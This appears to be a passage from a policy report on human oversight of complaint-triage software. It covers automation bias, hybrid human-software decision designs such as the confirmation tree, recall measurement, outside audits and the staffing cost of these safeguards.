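Reviewers can avoid anchoring on the software's answer if they record their own decision before seeing it. The EDPS suggests this for work that is not urgent. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, compares five ways of combining a person with software:

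- the software makes a suggestion before the person decides;
- the software raises an alert and a person checks it;
- the person forms a view and then sees the software's;
- another algorithm chooses whether the person or the software decides;
- the person and the software decide separately, and someone else settles any disagreement.

Barot favours the third and fifth because they let people form an independent judgment. She notes that the alert system works only if the software recognises every risky situation. Triage has the same weakness. But under the two she favours, people who have already committed to an answer may reject good advice.

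Another option is to hide the software's prediction in cases where it is likely to mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this in a clinical task. Hiding some predictions partly offset the harm from inaccurate ones, but also led clinicians to miss more of what they should have found. The researchers suspected that people may decide differently when told that a prediction is hidden, whereas earlier simulations had assumed that they act as if there were no software. A missing approval may influence a Canadian visa officer in the same way.

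### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a simple version of the fifth arrangement. A person and the software each make a decision without seeing the other's. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *m* the accuracy of the software. If their mistakes are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

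*accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the software are both right. The other two cover cases where either the first person or the software is wrong and the second person correctly breaks the tie.

For example, if people are right 80 percent of the time and the software 85 percent, the tree is right about 91 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for a majority vote among three people. The tree uses an average of 1.29 people per case, compared with 2.32 for a vote that stops once two people agree.

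The researchers tested the tree on six existing datasets, two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether people would be arrested again. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote and used 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions, but it was less accurate than the software alone on all six datasets. Mistakes were not independent in the real data, so the second person often failed to correct them.

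A follow-up paper, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the tree with the more common practice of showing people the software's advice. It used ten datasets, on tasks including medical diagnosis and misinformation detection, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. It needed a second person in about a fifth to a half of cases.

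| When the person and the software disagreed | People shown the advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software right: chose its answer | 34% | 71% |
| Software wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

The tree did better overall because the software was right 77 percent of the time. People who saw its advice tended to stick to their first answer, which helped when the software was wrong but hurt in the more common cases where it was right. The tree could therefore be a bad choice for people whose cases the software often misjudges, such as complainants in the language where its recall was 40 percent.

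Both studies recombined decisions that people had already made, so nobody served as a tiebreaker. Someone who knows that the first two disagreed might decide differently. The tasks also had two possible answers, one of them known to be correct, unlike many legal disputes.

The tree would not solve the problem of unread complaints, because it requires a person to read every case. Using it on all 100,000 complaints would take at least ten times the operator's review budget. It is more practical for the random sample, where the software's decision was always to close the complaint. A second person is needed only when the first disagrees with that decision, which is the check on 90 complaints described above. The sample would still undercount well-founded complaints if people tend to miss the same ones as the software.

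### Records, published figures and outside audit

Moving the threshold changes who gets a hearing, so operators should record each change. The record should include the old and new thresholds, who approved the change and why, and its expected effect on reviews and missed complaints. Operators should record new software versions in the same way.

Operators could publish how many cases they close unread, how long people wait, and their estimated recall with its margin of error, broken down by language. They should publish these together, because an operator that escalated everything would have perfect recall, but its reviewers might take months to reach each case. An operator could also improve its published recall by judging the sampled complaints too strictly, which is a reason to let outsiders check the sample.

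The EDPS calls for regular outside audits that cover the people as well as the software. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. That is a warning sign, but an agreement rate does not show how often the police were right to follow the recommendation.

Planted cases can provide a more direct test. The EDPS describes security software that inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An auditor could similarly submit 100 realistic, well-founded complaints and count how many reached a reviewer. If 60 did, recall for complaints of that kind would be about 50 to 70 percent. The auditor should then withdraw the planted complaints so that they take little of the reviewers' time.

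Outside auditors are also less likely to share the operator's interests. The EDPS reports a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness. The measures the EDPS discusses include rotating auditors and publishing the results of tests on human oversight, which would support the kind of institutional oversight Green proposed.

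An audit can uncover problems even where the law already requires random review. Bavaria's state audit office, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, reported serious defects in part of the system that sorts tax returns by risk. In May 2022 the state parliament asked the government to fix them. In its reply that November, the finance ministry discussed quality-assurance teams for the randomly selected cases.

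### Paying for the safeguards

If the operator cannot hire more reviewers, every safeguard takes time from other complaints. Suppose it gives up 1,000 of its 10,000 ordinary reviews to make time for the random sample, and drops the escalated complaints with the lowest scores. If a fifth of those are well founded, about 190 people lose a successful outcome, while the sample helps about 42. Measuring recall therefore means roughly 150 fewer successful complaints. Raising recall by two percentage points would more than make up for that, so the sample is worthwhile if the operator acts on what it learns.

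Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that going beyond a recall target is a major source of unnecessary cost in one common form of software-assisted document review, and developed statistical rules for when reviewers can stop. A complaints office could similarly set a target, measure recall, and use any spare time to review groups that fall below it.

Adding safeguards without adding staff can also make each review worse. If reviewers spend six minutes on each of 10,000 complaints, another 2,000 reviews would cut that to five, and time pressure makes people rely more on software. Managers can add to the pressure, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment. According to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. An operator that publishes its recall should also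 publish how long its reviewers spend on each case.
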